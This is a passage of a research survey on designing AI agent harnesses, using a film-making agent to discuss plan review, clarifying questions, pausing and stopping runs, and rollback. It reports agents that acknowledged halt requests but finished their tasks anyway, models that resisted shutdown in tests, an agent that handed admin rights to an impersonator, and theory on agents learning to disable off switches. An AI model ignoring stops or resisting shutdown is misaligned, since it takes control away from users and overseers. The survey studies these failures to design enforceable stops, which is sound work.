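The best evidence against relying on plan review comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an older and larger study than any of these. In it, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six original plans had mistakes.

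The researchers counted trust as *calibrated* if a person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups. A person who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%, and participants trusted nearly all of them. On the three tasks that began with flawed plans, their trust was calibrated in only 3% to 27% of cases. Editing the plan made no reliable difference, except on one task where it made calibration worse.

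Editing the plans slightly lowered their average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, mostly because people damaged plans that were already correct. But it helped with one currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into a single step and then carried out only one. Every run of that task failed without editing, and 10% to 13% succeeded with it. Correcting actions during the run helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Corrections raised the success rate there from about 5% to over 20%. Being involved in both planning and execution increased people's mental load.

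Some of this may no longer apply. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards, and the participants were paid online workers whose only incentive to do well was a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Every task had a right answer, and the instructions already contained the details needed to reach it, so an edit could only fix a mistake or introduce one. But editable plans are most promising when the user adds information the agent didn't have, as a filmmaker does by changing "red coat" to "green coat".

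Later work only partly answers the challenge. Cocoa's users found it easier to steer than chat, but the AMBIPOM study again found no improvement in plan quality, and its participants checked less as they tired. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, plan-based strategies were better at preventing problematic actions than at helping people correct them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they aren't approving everything. None of these studies tested whether people trust good plans more than bad ones. Even when a plan is good, agents sometimes depart from it.

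It therefore seems wise to use plan review to collect the user's preferences and leave factual errors to other checks. Software can verify that the shots add up to the right length or that the budget covers them, so the user can focus on preferences such as the coat.

### When a question is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is about software that can take the lead or leave it to the user. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes it, Horvitz treated whether to take the lead as a decision made under uncertainty about the user's goals and attention. The software weighs acting on its own against how much an interruption would disrupt the user, how useful a dialogue would be, and the option of waiting. The earlier rule for sorting the film's decisions, p × R > c, is a simple version of this idea.

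Here p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, R the cost of rework and c the cost of asking. The rule assumes that an answer settles the matter. If there is still a chance q that the result will be wrong after the user has answered, asking also costs q × R on average, so it is cheaper than guessing only when

(p − q) × R > c

Suppose q is zero, each shot costs $4, the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and answering a question takes $2 worth of the user's attention. If the agent doesn't ask, the user will first look at the film after eight shots, and a wrong coat would spoil five of them, or $20 of work. The expected loss is 0.3 × $20 = $6, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask. An extra's hat appears in only one shot, so the expected loss is 0.3 × $4 = $1.20, and the agent should guess and record its assumption. With these numbers, the agent should ask about any choice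 that affects two or more shots.

The harness should mark the assumption as a guess, store it with the extra, and link it to the shot. If a script change later puts the same extra in three more shots, R rises to $16 and the expected loss to $4.80, so the agent should then ask. A note in the conversation would be less reliable than this stored record. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) cites tests in which language models often committed to assumptions early in a conversation and failed to recover.

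The short form of the rule rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful in creative work.

- The user knows the answer. If the agent asks "Red or green?" in words, the user may say red and change their mind on seeing it. With a 20% chance of that, the gain from asking about the coat falls to (0.3 − 0.2) × $20 = $2, which only covers the cost of the question. Showing the reference image should lower q, so it may be worth paying for a picture before asking.
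- The agent can estimate p. A harness could start from how often this user has reversed similar guesses, but early in a project it will have almost no data.
- Redoing the work restores what was lost. A new take costs $4, but the expression the user loved in the old one may never come back. R should include that loss, even though nobody can price it precisely.
- Questions don't affect one another. In fact, too many questions tire people, while grouping them saves attention. If the user is already answering a question about the coat and the hat adds only $1 of effort, the agent should ask about both.
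- Waiting costs nothing. If the user is asleep, a question could hold up the film until morning. The agent can still generate the five shots without the heroine in the meantime.

The rule also shouldn't determine whether the agent has permission to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that no benefit, however large, can replace authorization. The agent still has to ask before emailing the client, even if the expected loss is only ten cents.

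In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version, in which an agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort of answering it. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without a separate threshold for each task. That is encouraging, though both benefit and effort are harder to quantify in film work.

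### How long a question can wait

An answer loses value as the agent does more work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of an answer at time t. C(t) is the agent's *commitment*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of its work already depends on the missing information. For the coat, C(t) could be the share of the heroine's shots that the agent has already made. If it has made five of seven, an answer can prevent waste only in the last two. The answer is then worth 0.3 × $8 = $2.40, compared with 0.3 × $28 = $8.40 before the first shot.

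One experiment tested how the timing of information affects an agent's success by removing details from 84 tasks and supplying them at set points in the run. The clearest results came from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions with software tools. When the agent never learned the missing goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 40% of cases. When it learned the goal 10% of the way through, the rate was 78%, almost as high as with complete instructions. When it learned the goal 30% of the way through, the rate was only 50%, and from 70% onward the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

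The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still had a 71% success rate, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On simulated office work, the agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference. The experiments also used few tasks, and the clearest result came from 18 combinations of task and model. For the film, it seems reasonable for the agent to ask about purpose, audience and visual style at the start, and to leave a choice that affects only shot 11 until it reaches that shot.

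Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are out of date, but a designer could easily repeat the test with a current agent.

### Who stops the work, and why

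In ordinary use, agents already stop to ask fairly often. Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic then had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 user interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
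|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
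| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The harness could prevent some of these stops. It can check before the run that the agent has the access it needs, so that a missing password doesn't stop the film overnight. Users also interrupted to supply context, and the agent could probably have asked for some of it. In 7% of interruptions, users wanted to do the next step by hand, which Cocoa's user steps would let them arrange in advance.

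Anthropic sees the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The data come from coding, where a choice between approaches is often technical. In a film, more of those choices would be about taste, and the agent would be less likely to find the answer by itself.

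### Training agents to ask

Models often guess because their training gave them little guidance on when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a company's losses when the table has figures for two years. A standard model answers immediately and gets it wrong. The paper's method, CIGAsk, uses one reward to teach the model when to ask and another to teach it which question will recover the missing fact. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents with tools. Its agent is meant to ask only if the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's next action.

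An agent that asks about everything would never miss a vague instruction, so a good test must include clear instructions too. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask for 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods asked at similar rates but differed considerably in accuracy.

Asking more questions doesn't always help, even when the request is vague. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks in which the agent questioned a simulated user before starting work. Results often leveled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. The researchers therefore trained a model to favor questions that affect the outcome and that users can answer. For example, a filmmaker can say whether a scene should feel lonely but may not know which focal length would achieve that.

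The choice of what to reward also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying a missing goal would raise the share of work that agents complete by 15.4 percentage points. Supplying a missing constraint would raise it by only 1.2 points, though agents would break fewer constraints. An agent trained only to finish a film would have little reason to ask about a constraint such as "no hoods", because it could finish the film without following it.

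The work closest to creative projects is probably *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which covers requests that many different results could satisfy. It trains agents with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions and don't tell the agent the limit. It then tests the agents with real people who write their own requests and decide when to stop answering. An agent that may get only one more answer has good reason to ask first about whatever would affect the result most.

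## Pausing, redirecting and stopping a run

An agent that asks good questions will still miss some, and users change their minds about answers they have already given. In either case, the user has to interrupt the run. Whether the interruption works depends mostly on the harness. The evidence comes from tests of agent software with scripted tool calls and from some web and server tasks. Nobody seems to have measured interruption in a creative agent.

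Suppose the message "Make her coat green" arrives when eight shots are finished. Shots 9 and 10 are rendering. The heroine doesn't appear in shot 9, and she wears a red coat in shot 10. Shot 11, the last one she appears in, is in the queue. One helper agent is drawing a poster from the red-coat image and another is composing music. The main agent also has an approval prompt open on the screen for emailing a preview to the client.

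### What happens after the message arrives

When a user sends a message during a run, the harness should first store it with the project, along with the time and the sender. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out rules drawn from building one harness and trying out ten others. One rule is that each message reaches the model in exactly one request, even if the harness restarts in between. This is hard because a message can arrive just as the agent finishes a turn, or sit in two queues at once. If the user writes "make the coat a bit darker" and the agent receives it twice, the agent may darken the coat twice and leave it nearly black.

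The harness also has to verify who is giving the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case where an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed their display name to match the owner's.

The harness then holds back new actions until it knows which ones the message affects. Joshi's rule for a full stop is that no tool call or request to the model may begin once the harness has accepted the stop. The harness has to check before each one, because checking only once per step can let a call start after the stop. It also has to withdraw any open approval prompt, or the user might click "Allow" a minute later and send the client a preview with the red coat.

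Common agent software often lets some actions run during a pause. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks with small scripted programs. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, a second action requested in the same step still ran during the pause, so rejecting the approval request came too late to prevent it. In the film, a prompt about the email would not hold back a $4 shot that the agent ordered alongside it. With live models choosing the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

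The harness can let a running call finish or try to cancel it, but a cancellation is often only a request. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test in which a twelve-stage job received a cancellation request after the third stage. The job stopped there if it checked for cancellation before each stage, but completed all twelve stages if it didn't.

In each of Khan's six frameworks, at least one kind of tool call still took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the framework had stopped waiting for the tool but left it running. Joshi found a similar fault in their own harness. When someone interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials.

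Video generators usually run on another company's computers, so the harness can't stop the job directly. It should show "cancellation requested" until the generator confirms the cancellation, and treat the $4 as spent until the generator reports otherwise.

**The harness stops affected helpers and queued jobs.** It takes shot 11 out of the queue, then follows the recorded dependencies from the red-coat image to the poster and stops the helper drawing the poster. The music doesn't depend on the coat, so its composer can carry on.

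*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows why following these links matters. In a smart-home test, a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. Once the assistant had read it, blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 faulty lamp commands that followed in an average run. Blocking every device command prevented them all, but also stopped 10 healthy commands from an unrelated agent. The paper's control system, also called Airlock, used a record of what each agent had read to stop the faulty commands and let the healthy ones through. But it could not repair the assistant's memory, and the assistant gave no correct answers afterward. A poster helper that has already read "red coat" may likewise need to be restarted from scratch as well as sent a new message.

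**The harness saves the state.** The log records the start of each call. If a crash leaves a call's outcome unclear, Joshi's harness gives the model a placeholder result with an instruction to check the outcome before repeating the call. *Agentao* (2026), another harness, gives every cancelled call an explicit result, so every call in the log has a recorded end.

The wording of these results should depend on whether the user refused the action. *Agentao* tells the model not to attempt a denied action by other means, which makes sense after a refusal. Joshi warns against using the same message when a stop merely closes an approval prompt. The user in the film example may still want to send a preview once the coat is green, but an agent that receives "denied" may never offer to send one again.

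**The agent takes in the instruction.** The new message has to change the project's specification as well as the conversation, or the model may keep writing "red coat" into its prompts. *GitHarness* (2026), a version-tracking system for agents, records which requirements still apply, so the agent can update outdated work and leave the rest unchanged.

Before spending more money, the film agent should say what it thinks has changed. It might list two shots still to make in green, a poster to redraw, and five finished shots that would cost $20 to redo. The user may want only some of this work done.

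**Work resumes.** The run should continue without repeating completed actions. Khan found that LangGraph, in both Python and JavaScript, restarts a paused step from the beginning. Anything the step did before the pause happens again, so the run could pay for a shot twice or send the same email twice. Three of the other frameworks keep the completed work. If the user has stopped the run for good, the harness must also record that, so that a restart doesn't resume the run.

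For the message about the coat, the sequence might work out like this:

| Work under way | What the harness does | What it reports to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shot 9, without the heroine | Lets it finish | The finished clip |
| Shot 10, with the red coat | Requests cancellation; if the clip arrives anyway, keeps it and marks it stale | "Cancellation requested", then the outcome |
| Shot 11, in the queue | Removes it | "Not started" |
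| Poster | Stops the helper | "Stopped by the user: the coat has changed" |
| Music | Lets it continue | Nothing |
| Preview email | Withdraws the approval prompt | "Not sent; the user did not refuse" |

### Cancelling now or waiting for the next step

A harness can interrupt the agent's current action to deliver a message or wait until the next *step boundary*, the point between two actions where the agent can safely take in a new instruction. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, supports both. According to its documentation page *Agent Intervention*, an ordinary message reaches the agent at the start of its next turn. Pressing Escape interrupts the model's writing or a pending tool call, and the person can then send a new instruction.

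Two other keys cancel a single tool call or the entire test task. After an interruption, Inspect gives the model a "cancelled" result for each unfinished call and adds the person's message. The log records the interruption and marks the message as coming from the operator.

Inspect also shows that redirecting an agent requires more preparation than stopping it. If the developer hasn't adapted the agent's main loop, a person can still watch the agent, cancel a tool call or end the task, but can't send it messages. The harness can stop almost any agent, but it can redirect one only if the agent's loop includes a step that reads new instructions.

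Other tools vary widely. The table combines Inspect's documentation with a comparison that Zhan and colleagues compiled from official documents and released software. A2A and MCP are both protocols. Agents use A2A to pass tasks to one another and MCP to connect to tools.

| Tool | What a person can cancel | What happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | A tool call, the current turn or the whole task | The model receives a "cancelled" result for each unfinished call |
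| LangGraph | One run or several | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may already have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, now or after the current turn | Some tools stop at their next waiting point; others run to the end |
| CrewAI | Nothing; it has only time and step limits | Human review comes after the action |
| A2A | One task at a time | The cancellation may fail |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |

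An action that could do harm, such as an email waiting to go out, should clearly be cancelled immediately. Whether to cancel a render depends on how the generator charges. Suppose shot 10 takes three minutes to render and costs $4, and the user's message arrives after one minute. If the generator charges the full price at the start, cancelling saves no money and loses a clip that might be useful for a flashback. If it charges by the second, cancelling saves about $2.67. Some actions, such as writing the project file, should always finish, because a half-written file may be worse than either the old version or the new one.

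Waiting for a step boundary is safer for the files but can be slow and expensive if the steps are large. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with an approval pause. All 577 other actions in the same step as a pause went ahead, and none of the 331 actions scheduled for later steps did. In the film, a one-shot step could produce at most $4 worth of red coats before the agent reads the message, while a four-shot step could produce $16 worth. Designers can make waiting much less costly by keeping steps small.

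A sensible default is to deliver ordinary messages at the next boundary and give the user a separate button for immediate interruption, so that the model doesn't have to infer whether "hang on" means stop now or finish this shot first.

### How well agents adapt to a change

A message delivered safely is of little use if the agent keeps following the old plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench to test whether agents change course. It has 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and a shop's management system.

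For each task, the researchers had a model split the original request into an incomplete or wrong first request and a later message that corrected it. The message could be an *addition*, which supplies a missing detail, a *revision*, which corrects a mistake, or a *retraction*, which drops a requirement. The agent carried out the first request to the end. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of that run's actions, inserted the message, and let the agent continue.

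They measured success with a curve, SR(k), which gives the share of all tasks in which the agent achieves the user's final goal within k actions of the interruption. For example, SR(10) = 50% means that half the tasks succeeded within ten further actions.

On additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The three open-weight models ended between 23% and 30%. The percentages for all six models rose quickly and then flattened at around ten actions, so agents that adapted mostly did so early.

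In one example, a user asked an agent whether walking or driving to a university would be quicker, then added that the starting point was a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form, so it compared times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the form and had the map recalculate the route. A film agent makes the same mistake if it promises a green coat but leaves "red" in the prompt for shot 10.

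Failed runs also tended to use more tokens. Zou and colleagues compared each interrupted run with one that never received the extra message. Where both failed on an addition, the interrupted run produced an average of 351 more tokens with Opus, 1,128 more with Sonnet and 2,624 more with Haiku, mostly on unproductive replanning. Where both succeeded, the interrupted run usually took slightly fewer actions, which suggests that the agent had built on its earlier work.

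The interruption itself rarely turned a success into a failure. For additions, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. In the four cases with Sonnet, the agent took an average of about 22 extra actions before failing.

Opus failed in 45% of its interrupted runs, but the experiment can't establish how many of those failures the interruptions caused. The comparison runs lacked information that the agent needed, so they measure how badly it does without the message, not how well it does with a complete request from the start. Some of the failures probably came from ordinary trouble with websites. In a separate test, success rose with the number of interruptions, from 21% after one to 42% after three for Opus, but each message supplied another necessary fact.

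Newer models have overtaken all six of those tested and would very likely score higher, but no one seems to have published a rerun with them. The shape of the curve may change less than the percentages. It suggests that the user should pause the agent if its next few actions don't reflect the change, because further attempts may only add to the cost. In a film, the harness can make this easy by showing the revised prompt for shot 10 before paying for the shot.

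### A stop that works without the agent's help

Redirecting an agent works only if it understands the new instruction, but stopping it shouldn't depend on the agent at all. The user may be stopping it because it has misunderstood something or is no longer following instructions.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking an agent to stop with forcing it to stop. Six models each worked through a simulated task 20 times, and partway through, a tool's output included a notice telling the agent to halt. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while each of the other models stopped in between zero and five. When the harness instead ended the run as soon as it detected the notice, all 120 trials stopped. The design guaranteed that result, but it does confirm that the mechanism worked with all six models.

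In another of Munirathinam's experiments, two OpenAI models received the halt request as a message in the conversation, where they would notice it. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials but stopped in none, usually finishing the task and mentioning the request afterward. Most of these models are now old, the trials were few, and current models may well be more obedient. But even an agent that obeys 99 times in 100 needs a stop that works when it doesn't obey. Perez also cites controlled tests in which some models actively resisted being shut down.

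The harness can enforce a stop because it carries out the model's requests. Khan's proposed fix is a separate gate that every action must pass through. The gate holds an action until the user decides, blocks rejected actions, prevents the same action from running twice, and lets nothing more through after a cancellation. It blocked every violation Khan measured in the six frameworks. In a customer-service test, it added about a millisecond to each write.

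These are the developer's own tests. The gate works only if the agent has no other way to act, such as its own password for the video generator. It also can't cancel a job that has already passed through it, so the user may still receive one more result with the red coat.

### Could an agent have no reason to resist?

Two well-known theoretical papers examine whether designers can build agents that have no motive to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that learn from rewards. They imagined a robot that gets a reward for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot may then learn to stay inside, or even to disable its off button, because interruptions reduce the reward it gets from going out.

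Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behavior that would be best without any interruptions. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Suppose it has just received reward r and reached situation s′. Two standard methods set the new estimate for its last action as follows, where Q is the estimated value of an action a′ and γ is the weight given to the future:

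Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that actually follows

Suppose r is 0 and γ is 1. The best action outside is worth 10, but it rains half the time, and then an interruption forces an action worth 2. Q-learning values going out at 10 because it considers only the best available action. Sarsa values it at 6 because it averages over the actions the robot actually takes. If staying inside is worth 7, the Sarsa robot stays in, while the Q-learning robot still goes out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under their conditions and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

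Those conditions are demanding. The agent must keep exploring, it must sometimes be able to act without interruption, and an interruption must change only its actions, without penalizing it. The result also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it doesn't protect against an agent that already plans to avoid the button.

Language models usually don't update their weights during a run, so stopping the film agent won't teach it to avoid being stopped later. But the next model could learn to avoid it if a developer trains that model on recorded runs and scores every interrupted film as a failure.

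*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, takes a different approach. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know for certain, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

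E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the film agent gives a new shot a 60% chance of being worth $10 to the user and a 40% chance of costing them $10. Acting is worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × $10 = $6, because the user stops the bad shots.

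The argument assumes that the robot cares only about the person's interests, is unsure what they are, and loses nothing by waiting. It also assumes that the person knows what they want. Once the robot is certain about U, waiting has no advantage. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth $6 − $10e, so the agent does better by ignoring the user once e exceeds 40%.

That last point is a serious weakness for creative work, where people often discover what they want by looking at drafts. An agent built on this reasoning might conclude that a tired user is wrong to stop the film. But users are entitled to stop their own film even for a bad reason, so the agent should always obey a stop, without weighing it against anything else. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot make evading a shutdown always impermissible,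 so the stop needs strict priority over every other goal.

Nobody has shown that current language models meet the assumptions of either paper. The theory may help developers train agents that accept interruptions more readily, but the harness still has to enforce the stop.

### Stopping by degrees

Interruptibility is another of the ten principles from the Singapore meeting. The principle also requires that people can reverse an agent's actions and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Developers should place these controls outside the agent's reasoning and provide graduated responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. The deployer decides how serious a problem must be to trigger each response. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

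In the film, the responses might look like this:

| Response | What the harness does | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Allows one render at a time | Two failed takes in a row |
| Pause | Starts nothing new and keeps the agent's place | Spending reaches $50 of the $60 budget |
| Isolate | Cuts off email and the video generator but still allows script edits | An attempt to email an unapproved address |
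| Terminate | Ends the run and withdraws all access | The agent tries to get around the isolation |

Graduated responses make it easier to intervene early, because the user doesn't have to choose between ignoring a small problem and ending the run. They also add ways for the harness to fail, so each response needs its own test. No study seems to have compared graduated responses with a plain stop button in creative work.

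Even a full stop should happen in steps. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The danger is far smaller with a film, but killing the harness while it writes the project file could damage eight finished shots. The harness should first block new actions, then cancel running jobs, finish any write in progress, and only then end the run.

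### Who may stop a run, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". Like the record-keeping duty in Article 12, this requirement very likely doesn't cover an ordinary creative agent, but it is still a useful standard. For the film, a safe state would mean playable shots, no running charges and a log that shows which outcomes are unknown.

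Perez objects that the Act requires a means of stopping without settling who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical function, and that any arrangement for it has to answer four questions:

- What can people technically stop, and how quickly?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
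- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

A working stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and later died. People passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to use it.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional means to stop informational, economic and societal harms, and the technical means to stop physical harms and those involving agentic systems. The incidents come from a database of harms, so the figures probably leave out many cases where someone stopped a system in time. A separate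 review of 40 AI governance documents found only seven with binding requirements on stopping.

Perez's conclusion that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem seems too strong for agents. Perez's own results suggest that the technical means to stop them are often missing, and Khan and Joshi's tests show that cancelled actions can keep running in software that reports them as stopped. Someone making a film alone also has few institutional questions to settle, since they have the authority to stop the run, know what they want, and can restart it whenever they like.

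Perez's questions arise in a studio when a client wants to halt a scene that the director has approved, or when a producer wants to stop the run because of its cost without understanding what work would be lost if a render stopped halfway. The studio could let any of them pause the run, but allow only the director to change the film and only the producer to raise the budget. The harness should enforce those permissions and show who paused the run, why, and who must approve resuming it.

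## Undoing work and redoing only what a change affects

After a user stops or redirects a run, some of the finished work is usually wrong. The user may want to restore an earlier version, or to keep most of the film and replace only what the change affects. Nearly all the evidence on how to do this comes from software tasks and simulated online services, though one study involved professional animators.

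### Three kinds of undo

An undo button can restore the agent's memory, meaning the messages and tool results the model works from. It can also restore the files and other project state, or try to reverse outside effects such as a payment or an email.

Suppose the user switches to the green coat, and the agent remakes shot 5 and emails it to the client. The user then decides red was better and presses undo. If the harness restores only the project, the agent's memory still contains the request for green and a finished green shot 5. If it restores only the agent's memory, the conversation is about a red coat while the project contains a green one, and the next shot may use the wrong image. If it restores both, the email has still been sent but the agent has no memory of it, so the agent may send the client a second preview without explaining why the coat has changed color.

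### Rewinding the agent and the project together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (August 2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's memory and its files together. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where cₜ is the agent's context (the text the model works from) and sₜ is the state of its files at step t. An agent that concludes it is stuck can then rewind:

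1. The agent chooses an earlier checkpoint, dₖ, from a list that summarizes what it did after each one.
2. It writes a *rewind memory*, a note on what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong.
3. The system restores the files to sₖ and the context to cₖ. It copies earlier tool results from its records and doesn't run the tools again.
4. The system adds the new note, and those from any earlier rewinds, to the restored context, and the agent tries another approach.

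Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended when it failed the same one five times in a row. They also removed one part of the system at a time. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| What the system does after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% |
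| Restores context and files, keeps the note | 87.8% |
| Restores files and keeps the note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Restores context and files, but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores context and keeps the note, but not files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding. If the system doesn't restore the files, the agent's context no longer matches what is in the folder. Without the note, the agent may repeat its mistake. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because only about 75% of tasks in the main comparison ended the same way in all three runs.

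In one task, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalog a folder that included six deliberately damaged test files. A wrong setting overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. One agent carried on and tried to recreate the damaged files, but couldn't match the originals. Another started from scratch after each failure, which restored the files but discarded its repairs. In 26 attempts, it never met all the requirements at once. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the overwrite, kept its repairs and finished the task.

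The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. Of 50 runs that had already failed, it rescued 30%, compared with 8% for carrying on. It restores only files in the agent's workspace. The bigger limitation for the film is that these agents had a test that reported each failure. No such test can detect that the user dislikes a coat, so the user will usually have to start the rewind.

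### What the agent should remember afterward

Notes from a failed attempt can do harm if they describe a state that the rollback has removed. After an undo, a note that the generator tends to render a certain shade of green as blue is still useful to the agent, but a note that shot 5 is finished is now false, because the harness has removed that version from the film.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method based on this distinction. The method keeps the goal, reusable facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, and the agent instead reads that state from the restored checkpoint.

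The agent can request a rollback but can't perform one. A reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether to go back. The reviewer also checks the run at intervals and rates how urgent the next check is, with ρ between 0 and 1. The next check comes after

L = Lmin + (1 − ρ) × (Lmax − Lmin)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgency of 0.75 means another check in five steps. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the method looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, which preserves as much good work as possible.

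Yu, Yao and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and GAIA. Its average success rate was the highest with every model, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it reached 50.66% and a method that only writes notes reached 52.63%. The researchers suspect that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

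On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent succeeded 67.89% of the time. Adding notes alone raised this to 70.48%, adding rollback alone raised it to 69.37%, and adding both raised it to 76.75%. An older rollback method succeeded on 53.51% of the same tasks and rolled back about three times as often. The two rollback methods differ in other ways, but the result suggests that rolling back at the first sign of trouble can hurt performance.

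A harness can make the same distinction when a user presses undo. It should keep "the user tried green and preferred red" in the agent's memory as history and delete "the coat is green".

### Effects outside the project

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email, so the harness needs a compensating action. *Planarian* (2026) combines checkpoints with compensating actions. It routes every call that changes a remote service through a proxy, which records how to compensate for the change, much like the reversal field in the film's action log. To roll back, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the local files. Reversing the order matters because later actions often build on earlier ones. If the agent created a shared folder and uploaded a preview to it, the system should remove the preview before the folder.

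*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) points out that a compensating action can itself fail. For instance, a correction may reach the client after they have forwarded the wrong preview to their boss. When an effect can be delayed, the paper favors holding it back until the harness has checked it.

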